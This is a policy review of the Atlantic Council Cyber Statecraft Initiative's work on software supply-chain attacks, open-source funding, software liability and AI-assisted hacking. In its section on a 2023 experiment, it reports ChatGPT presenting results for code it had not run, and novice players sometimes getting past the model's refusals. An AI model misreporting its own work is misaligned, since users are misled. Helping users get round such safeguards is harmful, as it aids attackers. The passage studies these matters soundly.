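# The Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative on software supply chains and AI security

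## What the Initiative is, and its record of software supply-chain attacks

The Cyber Statecraft Initiative is the cyber policy programme of the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank in Washington. *Atlantic Council Launches Cyber Statecraft Initiative and Names Jason Healey as Director* (Harmala, 2011) announced its launch in April 2011, in partnership with the internet infrastructure company VeriSign. Trey Herr now runs it as senior director. He also teaches security policy at American University and previously worked on cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, according to *Trey Herr*, his staff page on the site of the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

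The Initiative's staff and fellows write long reports, short policy briefs and commentary. They also convene a network of engineers, officials and technology users, which the Atlantic Council describes as a way to close the gap between those groups. Herr has testified to Congress twice on software security, in May 2021 and February 2022. The Initiative also started Cyber 9/12, a competition in which students respond to a fictional cyber crisis. Besides software supply chains and AI, its 2025 and 2026 publications, listed on the Atlantic Council's *Cyber Statecraft Initiative* page, cover the spyware market and technology companies' role in the war in Ukraine.

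The Initiative was part of the Atlantic Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security when Herr testified in 2021 and 2022. DFRLab's *Software Supply Chain Security*, a page from September 2023, lists it under the Digital Forensic Research Lab. On 21 May 2024 the Atlantic Council (2024) announced the Atlantic Council Technology Programs, a new group that placed the Initiative alongside the lab and three other programmes.

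The Atlantic Council takes money from several companies whose products the Initiative studies. Its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services in the $500,000 to $999,999 band and Google in the $250,000 to $499,999 band. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.com each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and the chip maker NVIDIA gave between $50,000 and $99,999. The Initiative addresses most of its recommendations to the US government, whose Defense and State Departments each gave the Council at least $1 million. Some technology companies gave more two years earlier. The Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) lists Meta above $1 million and Google one band higher than in 2025.

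Under the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, a publication represents its authors' views, not the institution's, and donors must accept that the Council controls the content and conclusions of any project they sponsor. The policy doesn't cover which subjects get funded, and the donor list is for the whole Council, so it doesn't show how much of this money reaches the Initiative. There is at least one sign that the Initiative's authors feel free to criticise. Their 2021 report on the Sunburst espionage campaign put Microsoft's products at the centre of the damage, even though the Initiative's director at the time used to work at Microsoft.

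### How a supply-chain attack works

Hardly any program is the work of a single company. Developers build on code that other people have written, much of it open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change it. Each open-source project has maintainers, often volunteers, who review changes, fix flaws and release new versions. Developers download the finished code in packages from public registries such as npm, the largest for the JavaScript language. Those packages depend on other packages in turn. *Breaking trust*, a July 2020 Atlantic Council report by Herr, William Loomis, June Lee and Stewart Scott, shows how far this dependence extends with an incident that involved no attack. A programmer withdrew 273 packages from npm, including left-pad, a trivial piece of code that pads text with zeros. So many programs relied on left-pad indirectly that hundreds of them failed every minute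 until npm restored it two hours later.

A software supply chain is all the code, tools, accounts and services from other parties that go into a piece of software and its updates. A supply-chain attack alters the software somewhere along that chain, so that victims install the attacker's code themselves from a source they trust.

The standard example is the 2017 NotPetya attack. Sandworm, a Russian hacking group, compromised an update for MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax preparation program. Once users installed the update, the malware spread from their computers across networks, using attack code stolen from US intelligence, and wiped the machines it reached. Ukraine was the target, but the infection spread worldwide and disrupted the shipping company Maersk, the courier FedEx and the drug maker Merck. The Atlantic Council's *Deep impact*, a chapter of the 2020 report, puts the damage above $10 billion.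 Installing updates promptly is standard security advice, but in this case following it let the attacker in. MEDoc was a commercial product, but the technique also works on open-source software.

### The Breaking Trust dataset

Herr's team began collecting such cases in autumn 2019, in a project called Breaking Trust. They used only public sources, searching the web by hand for news articles, company reports and researchers' write-ups. For each incident they recorded a date, the likely attacker, the final target and a short technical summary, then coded a set of categories defined in the codebook, the Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust*. "Attack vector" is how the attacker altered the code unnoticed, for example with a stolen certificate or through an account with edit permission. "Distribution vector" is how the altered code reached its victims, such as through a hijacked update, an open-source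 package or an app store. Other fields cover the kind of software and the harm done. An incident can have several values in one field, and the attacker's name and type are often "best guesses", according to the codebook.

The dataset includes both attacks and disclosures. In an attack, someone altered software to reach a target further along the supply chain. A disclosure is a published vulnerability that would have let someone do this but isn't known to have been used. The team included only vulnerabilities that would let an attacker inject malicious code, and they coded a disclosure made during an ongoing attack as an attack. In practice, they applied the term "attack" somewhat more loosely than its definition. The codebook has a category for apps that attackers wrote themselves and disguised as legitimate, such as a wallpaper app containing malware. A stricter coder would exclude many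 of these cases because no one tampered with anyone else's software.

Loomis, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Software supply chain security*, list three versions of the dataset:

| Version | Entries | Attacks | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 82 | 33 |
| 2021 | 161 | 117 | 44 |
| 2023 | 250 | 168 | 82 |

Citing the total as "250 attacks" therefore overstates the number of attacks by 82, because the total also includes disclosures. Between 2021 and 2023, disclosures nearly doubled while attacks grew by 44 per cent, so the total also overstates the growth in attacks. The September 2023 version was still the latest on the dataset's page in July 2026, even though the 2020 report recommended that industry publish a survey of public incidents every year.

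### Five trends, three groups of recommendations

The team identified five trends in the first 115 entries. States use supply-chain attacks to great effect, and attackers of all kinds abuse code signing, hijack updates, tamper with open-source software and get malicious apps into app stores.

The team linked 27 attacks to states and described this as almost a quarter of the dataset. That share is based on all 115 entries, including disclosures, which have no attacker. The 27 make up a third of the 82 actual attacks. China accounts for eleven, Russia for five, and North Korea and Iran for one each, though the evidence for Iran's is weak. The rest came from the United States, India, Egypt and Vietnam, apart from what seem to be three sophisticated attacks that nobody had attributed to a particular state. Eight of the eleven Chinese attacks used hijacked updates, and three of the five Russian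 ones had targets in the energy sector. The state share is a little lower in the larger 2021 version of the dataset. Herr, Loomis and colleagues (2021) counted at least 32 state attacks among 117 in *Breaking Trust*, a set of conference slides.

Code signing makes it difficult to hijack a software update. The developer computes a short digest of the program, called a hash, and encrypts it with a private key that only the developer holds. The user's computer decrypts the hash with the matching public key and compares it with a hash computed from the copy it received. If the two match, the code is what the developer signed. An attacker can get around this by stealing a key, buying one (the most trusted certificates cost around $1,600 on underground markets), forging a signature where the cryptography is weak, or inserting malicious code before the developer signs. In 2017, attackers broke into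 a developer's account at the maker of CCleaner, a popular clean-up tool, and obtained a valid certificate for their own version of it. The update reached more than two million computers. The attackers then sent a second, stealthier program to about twenty of the affected technology companies.

Attacks on open-source projects mostly took less effort. Attackers took over an account, or uploaded a package whose name was one typing error away from a popular one. In February 2020, two accounts put more than 700 such packages on the registry for the Ruby language and got over 100,000 downloads; the malware diverted Bitcoin payments. Herr's team judged that criminals were usually behind such attacks, that the malicious code was generally found quickly, and that the consequences were rarely the most serious. They described attacks on app stores in much the same terms, and counted four successful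 attacks on Apple's store and more than a dozen on Google's and other stores.

The report ends with seventeen recommendations in three groups. To improve the baseline, the US standards agency NIST should add a supplement on supply-chain security to its main catalogue of security controls, and the big cloud companies should publish ready-made implementations that even a three-person start-up could use cheaply. To better protect open source, Congress should fund security work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and make operators of large code repositories and app stores liable for up to $100,000 each time they fail to enforce basic practices. To counter what the team calls systemic threats, allied governments should investigate and attribute attacks together, US intelligence should study the ties between state hackers and criminal groups, and agencies such as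 the NSA should favour disclosing flaws they find in code signing.

The incidents support these proposals unevenly. Support is strongest for the baseline proposals. Hijacked updates recur throughout the decade, and attackers usually got into accounts and build servers, the machines that turn source code into finished software, rather than breaking the cryptography. Ordinary network security can protect those accounts and servers. The dataset offers very little support for liability. It shows that bad code gets into repositories, which no one disputed, but not whether the threat of damages would keep it out. It also can't show which precautions work, because it lists only attacks and leaves out projects that took precautions and escaped.

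### Sunburst

Less than five months after the report appeared, the largest case yet became public. In 2019 intruders had got into the build system of SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, and added a small malicious change to its Orion product. Unaware of the change, SolarWinds signed the altered version and sent it out as an update. More than 18,000 organisations received it between February and June 2020. The intruders actively exploited only about a hundred victims across the wider campaign, including the US Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, and took email and files.

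*Broken trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) argued that SolarWinds was only part of the campaign, which it preferred to call Sunburst. CISA had estimated that up to 30 per cent of the compromises involved no SolarWinds software. In nearly every case, the intruders moved through victims' networks by abusing Microsoft's identity products, which control who may log in to what, and so reached the victims' Office 365 mail in the cloud. The campaign closely resembled seven earlier supply-chain attacks, going back to 2012. The paper concluded that Sunburst was a failure of strategy more than of technology. Its twelve recommendations ask the government to rank its systems by risk and concentrate on the most important, to get cloud services that customers can realistically defend, and to let federal security policy adapt faster. The seven precedents establish that the technique was familiar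 and that Washington had had warning. It is harder to say whether a better strategy would have stopped this adversary, and the paper makes the more modest claim that existing policy, carried out better and faster, could have limited the harm.

### The trends against later attacks

Herr's team called the dataset a "consistent but not random sample", claimed no statistical significance, and said they drew no conclusions about how frequent attacks are. The dataset omits incidents that never became public and many from countries that security companies watch less closely. Yet the Atlantic Council's 2020 report closes by stating that attacks had become "only more common and effective" over the decade, and Herr and colleagues repeated the rise in frequency as a finding the following year. An increase in public reports might equally be due to more attacks or to more researchers looking for them,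 and this dataset can't be used to determine which.

One can compare the trends with later attacks. The Shai-Hulud worm infected its first npm package on 14 September 2025, and public reports followed on 16 September, according to a timeline by the security company UpGuard. CISA's alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number of compromised packages at over 500. The malware searched the infected environment for credentials, in particular access tokens for GitHub, where developers store and share code, and keys to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It sent these to the attacker and also posted them publicly. It then logged in to npm as the developer whose credentials it had stolen, inserted itself into other packages and published them as new versions, which infected more developers.

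The attack on Axios was narrower and better targeted. Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to exchange data over the web, and its two affected release lines have more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the attack for Google in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*. On 31 March 2026, someone who had taken over a maintainer's account released two new versions of Axios that pulled in an additional package. npm runs a package's installation script automatically, and this package's script checked the operating system, fetched a matching back door and then tried to delete its own traces. The two versions were available for about three hours. At an even rate, the larger line alone would have been downloaded about 1.8 million times in that period, but presumably far fewer machines were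 infected, since many projects fix the exact version they use.

Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to a financially motivated group with links to North Korea, because the back door was an updated version of one the group had used before and some of the servers overlapped. In the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), Sara Ann Brackett of the Initiative notes that the attack affected a developer tool at OpenAI and could have let someone abuse the certificate that vouches for OpenAI's software on Apple computers. This is the same code-signing problem as in 2020, but here it resulted from an open-source compromise.

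More worms followed within weeks. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two campaigns in April 2026 and two further waves in May. It attributes the May waves to a group called TeamPCP and adds that copycats have since made attribution harder. Google links the group's earlier credential thefts to extortion. On 1 June, a worm named Miasma appeared in at least 32 releases of packages for Red Hat's cloud console. Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026) puts the packages' combined downloads at roughly 80,000 a week, far fewer than Axios. In a later wave on 24 June, the attackers used one maintainer's account to update more than 20 package versions in under three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026), which relays findings by Microsoft.

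The 2020 point about trusted release channels has held up very well. Brackett observes that the worms target maintainers' accounts and the infrastructure for releasing code, and need no vulnerability in the packages themselves. The description "quickly discovered" also holds, if hours or a couple of days count as quick. But quick discovery is less reassuring now, because a worm that republishes itself can do most of its damage in that time, and the credentials it steals remain useful to the thief until their owners replace them.

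The claim that attackers are "usually criminals" is more doubtful. Coders using the codebook must choose between "state" and "criminal", but the Axios attackers, who have a North Korean link, seem to be both, a group with ties to a government that works for money. That one attack can't disprove a claim about what is usual, and TeamPCP looks like an ordinary criminal group. The only North Korean entry in the 2020 data was very different. In 2013, attackers hijacked the updates of two South Korean file-sharing services to knock government websites offline. The study of ties between states and criminals that Herr's team asked for in 2020 looks more useful now than it did then.

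*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) cites counts of malicious open-source packages that rise from 929 detected in 2020 to 459,070 in 2024. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) gives the software company Sonatype's running total of over 1.2 million. These figures are not comparable with the Initiative's 250 entries, since a single incident may involve hundreds of packages. The Ruby campaign of February 2020 would by itself make up three quarters of that year's 929. The counts also depend heavily on who is scanning and what they scan. Still, people searching by hand can't keep pace with numbers like these, so the Initiative's dataset is best read as a collection of notable cases.

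Hamer and colleagues instead studied three attacks in great depth: SolarWinds; Log4j, a logging library with a serious accidental flaw; and XZ Utils, a compression tool whose attacker worked through the people around the project. They chose these three because the way in was different each time, so this sample isn't random either. Two researchers separately coded 106 reports on the attacks and then settled their disagreements. They found 114 distinct attack techniques, only twelve of which appeared in all three cases. Next they matched the techniques against 73 protective measures from ten security frameworks, several from the US government, to see which measures would have countered the most techniques.

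Their top three measures were limiting what each account may do, monitoring systems, and controlling traffic at the edges of a network. This agrees with what Herr's team had concluded from hijacked updates in 2020, that the weak spot is everyday organisational security and rarely the cryptography. It gives less support to the idea of a better standard as the central remedy. An organisation that adopted every measure in all ten frameworks would still have been exposed, because three measures needed against the attacks appeared in none of them, including making open-source software sustainable.

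## Who should pay for the security of open-source software

Keeping an open-source project secure takes someone's time, and usually nobody has agreed to pay for it. A company that buys software can demand a fix under its contract with the seller, but one that downloads an open-source package has only a licence, which typically offers the code "as is", with no warranty. Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding the success trap*, attribute the shortage of money to the lack of a sale. The code may be worth a great deal to its users, but it is free, so none of that value reaches the maintainers. The problem gets worse as a package succeeds, since a hobby project becomes critical only because other people build on it, often without the author knowing. Scott and colleagues conclude that the biggest users should carry most of the responsibility, and that governments should support open-source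 code as they support infrastructure.

They wrote the report with the Open Source Policy Network, a group of developers, maintainers and others with a stake in open source. The Initiative convenes the network to develop policy proposals, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Open-Source Policy Network*. A survey for the report could have reached more than 2,000 people, but only 46 answered, 29 of them maintainers. Thirty-two respondents agreed that government support must include direct funding. When asked which one party should take on more responsibility for security, 20 chose industry as a whole, nine chose technology vendors, eight chose government and two chose developers. One respondent had seen a user ask when the critical flaws in a widely used project would be fixed. The project's only maintainer replied that "it simply depends on my spare time".

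With so few answers, the survey is weak evidence about open-source developers in general, as the authors admit. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which helped fund the report, also had an interest in its conclusions. OpenSSF is an industry body within the Linux Foundation, which the report lists as one of the suitable channels for public money. Ramaswami and Scott later summarised the report for OpenSSF's readers.

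### Water, finance and roads

Scott and colleagues want companies to take responsibility for making the open-source code they use safe, just as water suppliers treat river water before sending it to homes. Nevada requires water suppliers to write conservation plans, and large users of open source could write similar plans showing which projects they depend on and how they support them. The US Environmental Protection Agency shields volunteers who clean up abandoned mines from liability, and similar protection could encourage people to rescue abandoned packages. Unlike water, code isn't used up when a company runs it, so a quota would make no sense, but heavy use can exhaust the maintainers' time.

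Scott and colleagues compare the hidden risk in software to the hidden risk in capital markets. Before the 2008 crisis, investors held mortgage securities without understanding what was in them, and companies often know as little about their software. About 60 per cent of uses of Log4j, a logging library that had a serious flaw, were indirect, through some other component. They want vendors to supply a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. A government office would combine these lists, find the packages that much other software relies on, and eventually run stress tests, as regulators do with banks. The office would be modelled on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the United States set up after the crisis. The council can impose stricter rules on important financial institutions, but an unpaid maintainer might quit if subjected to such rules,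 so the office would offer help instead. It would also have to guard its findings, because a list of the most critical packages is just as useful to attackers.

The comparison with roads and bridges comes from a 2016 report by the writer Nadia Eghbal, and it supports steady public spending. Most roads are free to use, and a collapsed bridge attracts money more easily than routine repairs do. The US Highway Trust Fund pays for construction and upkeep, mostly through grants to state and local governments, and a fund for open source could work through software foundations in the same way. Raising the money is harder. Fuel taxes feed the highway fund, so drivers pay roughly in proportion to their use, and the tax falls on something harmful. Using open-source code harms nobody, and Scott and colleagues don't want to discourage it. They propose regular funding from Congress, a small share of corporate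 taxes and perhaps tax credits for donors. Their proposals are sensible enough but give up the link between use and payment, which was their report's starting point.

The comparison with water suggests that large users should pay for open-source security, while the one with roads suggests that taxpayers should. The comparison with finance is mostly about finding where the risk lies before anyone spends money.

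### What became of the proposals

The report makes seven recommendations, five of them mainly for the US government:

| Proposal | Who would act |
|---|---|
| Open-source offices in government, possibly with a chief open-source officer in each agency | Office of Management and Budget or General Services Administration |
| Guidance on responsible use, which agencies could consider when choosing vendors | NIST |
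| Office of Digital Systemic Risk Management, to find critical packages | CISA |
| Fund for urgent needs, up to tens of millions | CISA |
| OSS Trust for long-term upkeep, growing to hundreds of millions | Congress |
| Standard for companies that contribute to projects | Experienced companies and foundations |
| Scheme for adopting neglected packages | Companies and non-profits |

The known US follow-up is much smaller. CISA published a roadmap for open-source security in September 2023, and an interagency group, the Open Source Software Security Initiative, issued an end-of-year report in January 2024. Neither is one of the offices or funds in the table, and it is unclear how active either still is in 2026. The Cyber Statecraft Initiative cannot claim much credit for them, since the White House had already held a summit on open-source security in January 2022, soon after the Log4j flaw became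 public.

The plan relied on Congress, but the bill that Scott and colleagues repeatedly cite had lapsed with the old Congress in January 2023, a month before their report appeared. That Senate bill, the Securing Open Source Software Act of 2022, would have required CISA to assess open-source risks and several agencies to pilot open-source offices. The National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 did adopt one principle from the plan, placing responsibility on those best able to prevent harm and not on the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product. But Scott and colleagues already knew that the White House was planning this protection, and had called it "underwhelming" given how much support open source needed.

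*Fostering Open Source Software Security* (Herpig 2023) also proposes a government office, in this case for Germany. Herpig credits the Initiative and its network with making the project possible, and three of the Initiative report's four authors sat in the working group. Scott and colleagues would put the offices close to budgets and purchasing, while Herpig would start with a security office inside the national cybersecurity agency, where it could use existing staff and incident-response procedures. Its first job would be an inventory of the open-source software in government systems and critical infrastructure.

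Herpig acknowledges that an office in this location would put security ahead of innovation, and that many developers distrust anything close to the intelligence services, so it should stay out of agencies that intercept communications or hack. Herpig also notes that there is no data yet on whether such an office would work. But Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which dates from October 2022, was already providing public money for open source before either paper was published.

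### Do funded projects have better security?

A trust worth hundreds of millions is a good idea only if money makes projects more secure. In *O$$ Security*, Meyers and Brackett (2024) looked for evidence of this in the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages and the 1,000 npm packages used by the most other packages. They studied general funding, which comes without a specific security goal. They used a program to check each project for six kinds of this funding, including GitHub Sponsors, the fundraising platform Open Collective, and Tidelift, a company that passes money from businesses to maintainers.

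They measured security with OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that runs automated checks on a project and combines the results into a score from zero to ten. It checks, for instance, whether someone reviews changes before they go in, whether the project signs its releases and whether it has a security policy. These were the average scores:

| Funding | Python | npm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
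| GitHub Sponsors, individual contributors | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| GitHub Sponsors, organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |
| Open Collective | 6.36 | 5.42 |

In Python, every kind of funding in the table was associated with a significantly higher score. In npm, where funding is more common, funded projects as a whole did no better than unfunded ones, and only organisational sponsorship and Open Collective were associated with a significant difference. Meyers and Brackett conclude that more money "kind of" means better security, which is a fair summary of the Python results but overstates the link in npm.

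They also found higher scores among projects with several funders. Python projects with one funder averaged 5.25, hardly more than those with none, but projects with two averaged 6.41. This is a little surprising, because respondents to the 2023 survey considered the number of sponsors a poor guide to a package's risk. The npm figures are less reliable. The study lists 164 npm projects with three funders, which is probably a misprint for a number nearer 16, because 164 would imply more than 1,300 project-funder pairings, while the study's count by type of funding totals 877. If it is a misprint, the npm result for three or more funders comes from fewer than 30 projects.

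Despite its title, the study records only whether a project had a given source of funding, not how much money it received. It also captures a single moment, so it can't show whether the funding or the good practices came first. A well-run project with energetic maintainers is better at attracting sponsors and would probably score well without them. Support from a software foundation might also raise both funding and scores.

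Tidelift followed 26 projects for twenty months while paying their maintainers to improve particular Scorecard results. The projects' scores rose steadily over that period, while those of a loosely defined comparison group stayed flat or fell. This makes it more likely that payment can change practices, but the maintainers were being paid to improve the measure itself. The effect can also be narrow, as the npm results show. Tidelift requires the projects it funds to have a security policy, and they scored 6.5 points above unfunded projects on that check but 3.7 points below them on the use of tools that keep dependencies up to date. The two groups' overall averages were almost the same.

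A high score doesn't guarantee security either. Scorecard can miss a paid audit that finds and fixes serious flaws, and it can fail a project for giving its security policy the wrong filename. None of its eighteen checks deals directly with how maintainers protect their accounts, which is where the Axios attack began. The study's web edition, the Atlantic Council's *O$$ security*, suggests tracking funding and scores over time or, better, funding randomly chosen projects and comparing the results. The evidence so far would justify a modest fund that worked this way, but not hundreds of millions in general funding on security grounds alone.

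### Making vendors answer for their products

Liability would shift the cost from taxpayers to software companies and, through prices, to their customers. Most vendors' contracts disclaim nearly all responsibility for flaws. Many US states also bar product liability claims for purely financial losses that the contract doesn't cover, and those are the losses insecure software usually causes. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy revived the idea of holding vendors liable. In *Design questions in the software liability debate*, Hamin, Brackett and colleagues (2024) divided the question into separate choices and coded the positions of 123 articles, the oldest from 1967, though they don't claim that their selection is representative.

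A liability law has to define when a company is liable. Under a negligence standard, the customer must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a defect is enough, however careful the company was. The articles discuss the two about equally often, and neither has become dominant over the decades. A negligence standard also needs a definition of "reasonable". Judges could develop one case by case, which takes years, or the law could refer to an existing list such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. In a June 2024 study for the Atlantic Council, Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin examined 47 cases that the Federal Trade Commission had brought over companies' cybersecurity to see what "reasonable" has meant in practice.

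A safe harbour would protect a company from lawsuits if it could prove it had followed a set list of practices. Companies would gain certainty but have little legal reason to do more than the list requires, and customers harmed by a compliant company's flaw would get nothing. The case for a safe harbour therefore depends on whether the law is meant to change companies' behaviour or to compensate victims. Of the articles, 56 endorsed compensation as a goal, 41 endorsed better incentives, and some endorsed both. Hamin and colleagues found much less discussion of what should happen when a vendor has released a fix and the customer hasn't installed it.

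Only nine articles considered whether open-source authors should be liable, and none was in favour. Hamin and colleagues also oppose it, because the threat of lawsuits would drive volunteers away and because a package may have hundreds of contributors, so it isn't obvious whom to sue. They would instead require vendors to use open-source code responsibly, which would give vendors a reason to check it and help fix it. Jeff Wayman and Brian Fox made a similar case in an October 2023 brief on software recalls, listed on the Atlantic Council's *Policy Challenges for a Critical Digital Ecosystem*. The Initiative has also softened its position on code repositories. In 2020 it wanted Congress to fine them for failing to enforce basic practices, but Scott and colleagues want repositories to provide security tools and explicitly don't hold them responsible for all the code they host.

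The most serious objection to liability is that it could bankrupt a company overnight. Every customer has an identical copy of the code, so one flaw affects all of them at once. Lawfare points out that the damages from a faulty update like the one from the security company CrowdStrike could exceed a vendor's annual revenue within hours. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey proposes limiting this risk with a short list of clear rules that no product may break and a safe harbour for companies whose development process is good enough. But a company that fell slightly short of the safe harbour could still face ruin, and Dempsey finds that none of the existing frameworks for secure development is definitive enough to serve as the standard. Difficulties like these, along with industry warnings about damage to innovation, are why the idea had got nowhere in Washington when The Record reported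 on it, despite the Biden administration's interest.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act avoids unlimited damages by relying on regulators and capped fines. It applies to products with digital elements on the European market, and regulators can act before anyone is harmed. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but critical products need an outside assessor. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of a company's annual sales, whichever is higher. The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to OpenSSF's *Open Source Software in Public Policy*. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the whole act applies from 11 December 2027.

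Early drafts alarmed open-source developers, who feared that the duties would fall on them. Hamin, Herr and Scott (2023) called their anger "rightful" in *Three Questions on Software Liability*. The final act distinguishes manufacturers from "stewards", such as foundations that support open-source projects, and gives stewards lighter duties. This is close to what the Initiative wanted, which was for the company that sells a product to be responsible for the open-source code inside it.

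The act creates no fund for maintainers, so they benefit only if manufacturers send their fixes back to the original projects or pay for the work. While preparing for the act, for example, Ericsson's software division gave up its private copies of open-source code and contributed more than 1,400 updates and security fixes to the original projects. OpenSSF, which published that account, has an interest in promoting it. Most companies are probably much less prepared, since OpenSSF reported in August 2026 that 66 per cent of organisations were unaware of the coming deadlines.

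## Whether AI helps hackers: the 2023 experiment and the events of 2026

Open-source maintainers were already short of time when AI models began finding flaws in their code faster than the maintainers could fix them. In 2023, when models were still poor at finding flaws, the Initiative studied how much help hackers got from generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound on request (Hamin and Scott, 2024, *Hacking with AI*).

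They condensed the fourteen steps in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, into five phases of an attack. An attacker gathers information about the target, gains access, moves to more valuable parts of the network, and then does the intended damage, such as stealing or encrypting files. The fifth phase, avoiding detection, continues throughout the attack.

For each phase, Hamin and Scott considered both expert and novice attackers. If AI makes experts more capable, state-backed spies become a greater threat to sensitive systems. If it helps novices, ordinary businesses face more fraud and ransomware, even if no single attack is very clever. Most of the evidence came from published research and from accounts by people who had tried the tools. Those people were often experts who knew what to ask, so Hamin and Scott ran an experiment to see how novices would do.

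### The 2023 experiment

For a week in June 2023, four people played online games that teach the basics of penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Three had never written code and the fourth had three years' experience. In one series of games, the players looked for hidden files and passwords on a server, and the other series used a website with deliberate weaknesses. The levels got harder, and each ended with the password for the next. On each level the players used either ChatGPT, running the GPT-3.5 model, or Google Search and other web pages. Hamin and Scott recorded how long each level took, how difficult the player found it and what the player thought of the tool.

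ChatGPT was most useful for small, well-defined tasks. Players got a working command from it much faster than from a web search, and several liked being able to ask what the command did. It was less useful on open-ended levels. One of the hardest levels required players to work backwards from an encrypted value, and ChatGPT put the steps in the wrong order and gave results for code it hadn't run. One of its answers had 25 of 30 characters right, with the mistakes in the middle, where a novice could easily miss them. A wrong value like this misled one player for more than an hour. The player described ChatGPT's approachability as "false comfort", because the conflicting results of a web search at least teach people to be suspicious.

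The model generally refused broad questions about breaking in, although players sometimes got around the refusals. Hamin and Scott concluded that the model wasn't ready to guide a novice through an attack but could already write useful pieces of code.

Four players are enough to show that something is possible, such as untrained users getting past a safeguard, but too few to measure how much faster ChatGPT makes a hacker, because people differ in ability, levels differ in difficulty and everyone improves with practice. Hamin and Scott present the results as observations and quotations, without average times. The players, named in the acknowledgements as Sara Ann Brackett, Will Loomis, Jen Roberts and Emma Schroeder, weren't typical novices, since all four were colleagues of Hamin and Scott who worked on cyber policy. GPT-3.5 wasn't OpenAI's best model at the time, and Hamin and Scott recommended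 repeating the experiment with newer ones.

### The verdicts of 2024

Hamin and Scott combined these observations with the published research to reach a verdict for each phase. They split "gaining access" in two, because tricking a person and finding a flaw in software take different skills:

| Phase | Does AI make experts more capable? | Does AI bring in novices or help them do more? |
|---|---|---|
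| Gathering information | Maybe | Yes |
| Gaining access by deceiving people | Yes | Yes |
| Gaining access by finding vulnerabilities | No, but likely to improve | No |
| Moving through the network | No | Maybe, limited by reliability |
| Doing the damage | No | Maybe, limited by reliability |
| Avoiding detection | No, but likely to improve | No |

The conclusion that AI helps experts deceive people is based mainly on deepfakes, meaning faked voices and video. In two studies, people clicked on malicious links less often when the emails were written by AI than when they were written by skilled humans.

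Solid evidence supported the "no" for finding vulnerabilities at the time. In a 2021 study, an OpenAI model trained on code did no better than rudimentary scanning tools. In a 2023 test on Java code, GPT-3.5 did not significantly outperform a program that guessed according to how common each flaw was. Hamin and Scott expected research on defensive tools to help attackers too. They rated the likelihood of a substantial improvement as medium and its impact as high.

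Hamin and Scott also considered agents, models connected to other software so they can take a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In a test of 27 models, the best, GPT-4, completed 42 per cent of command-line tasks and 29 per cent of web-browsing tasks. That might be good enough for gathering information, where a failed attempt matters little, but not for a whole attack. They found no evidence that a model could carry out several phases of an attack by itself, and warned that a model with that ability would be an extreme risk.

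DFRLab's August 2024 issue brief, *AI in Cyber and Software Security*, dealt with what would make AI more dangerous or more useful in security. Its drivers of risk include convincing impersonation, above-human skill at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability to chain steps together, and access to tools such as programs that run code. Skill at finding flaws is also a driver of opportunity, along with low cost, education and a good fit with software that developers already use. How much that skill helps a small project depends on the other conditions and on how many false alarms someone there has to check. The brief also suggested that AI could propose fixes much faster than it located flaws, but by 2026 fixing was the slower part.

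### What changed by 2026

The conclusion that AI did not help hackers find vulnerabilities held for about two years. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the share of flaws that models found on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

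In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Hamin and Scott's verdict on agents is also out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Hamin and Scott picked the right skills to watch and made clear that their verdicts were temporary, but anyone still relying on their table in 2026 would be badly misled.

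In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about or haven't yet fixed. Roberts, one of the four players in 2023, writes in the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching* that the flaw would have bypassed two-factor authentication across Google products. IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) instead places it in an unnamed open-source tool for web administration. The attackers, apparently a criminal group, also needed valid login details, and the vendor fixed the flaw before the mass attack they had planned.

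Google's evidence included over-explained comments in the attack code and a severity score that the model had made up. These are better signs that AI wrote the code than that it found the flaw. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that there are "probably many more" such cases. That is plausible, since most AI-written attack code would lack such obvious signs, but a single case can't show how common they are. The people behind Shai-Hulud and the attack on the Axios library didn't need a zero-day.

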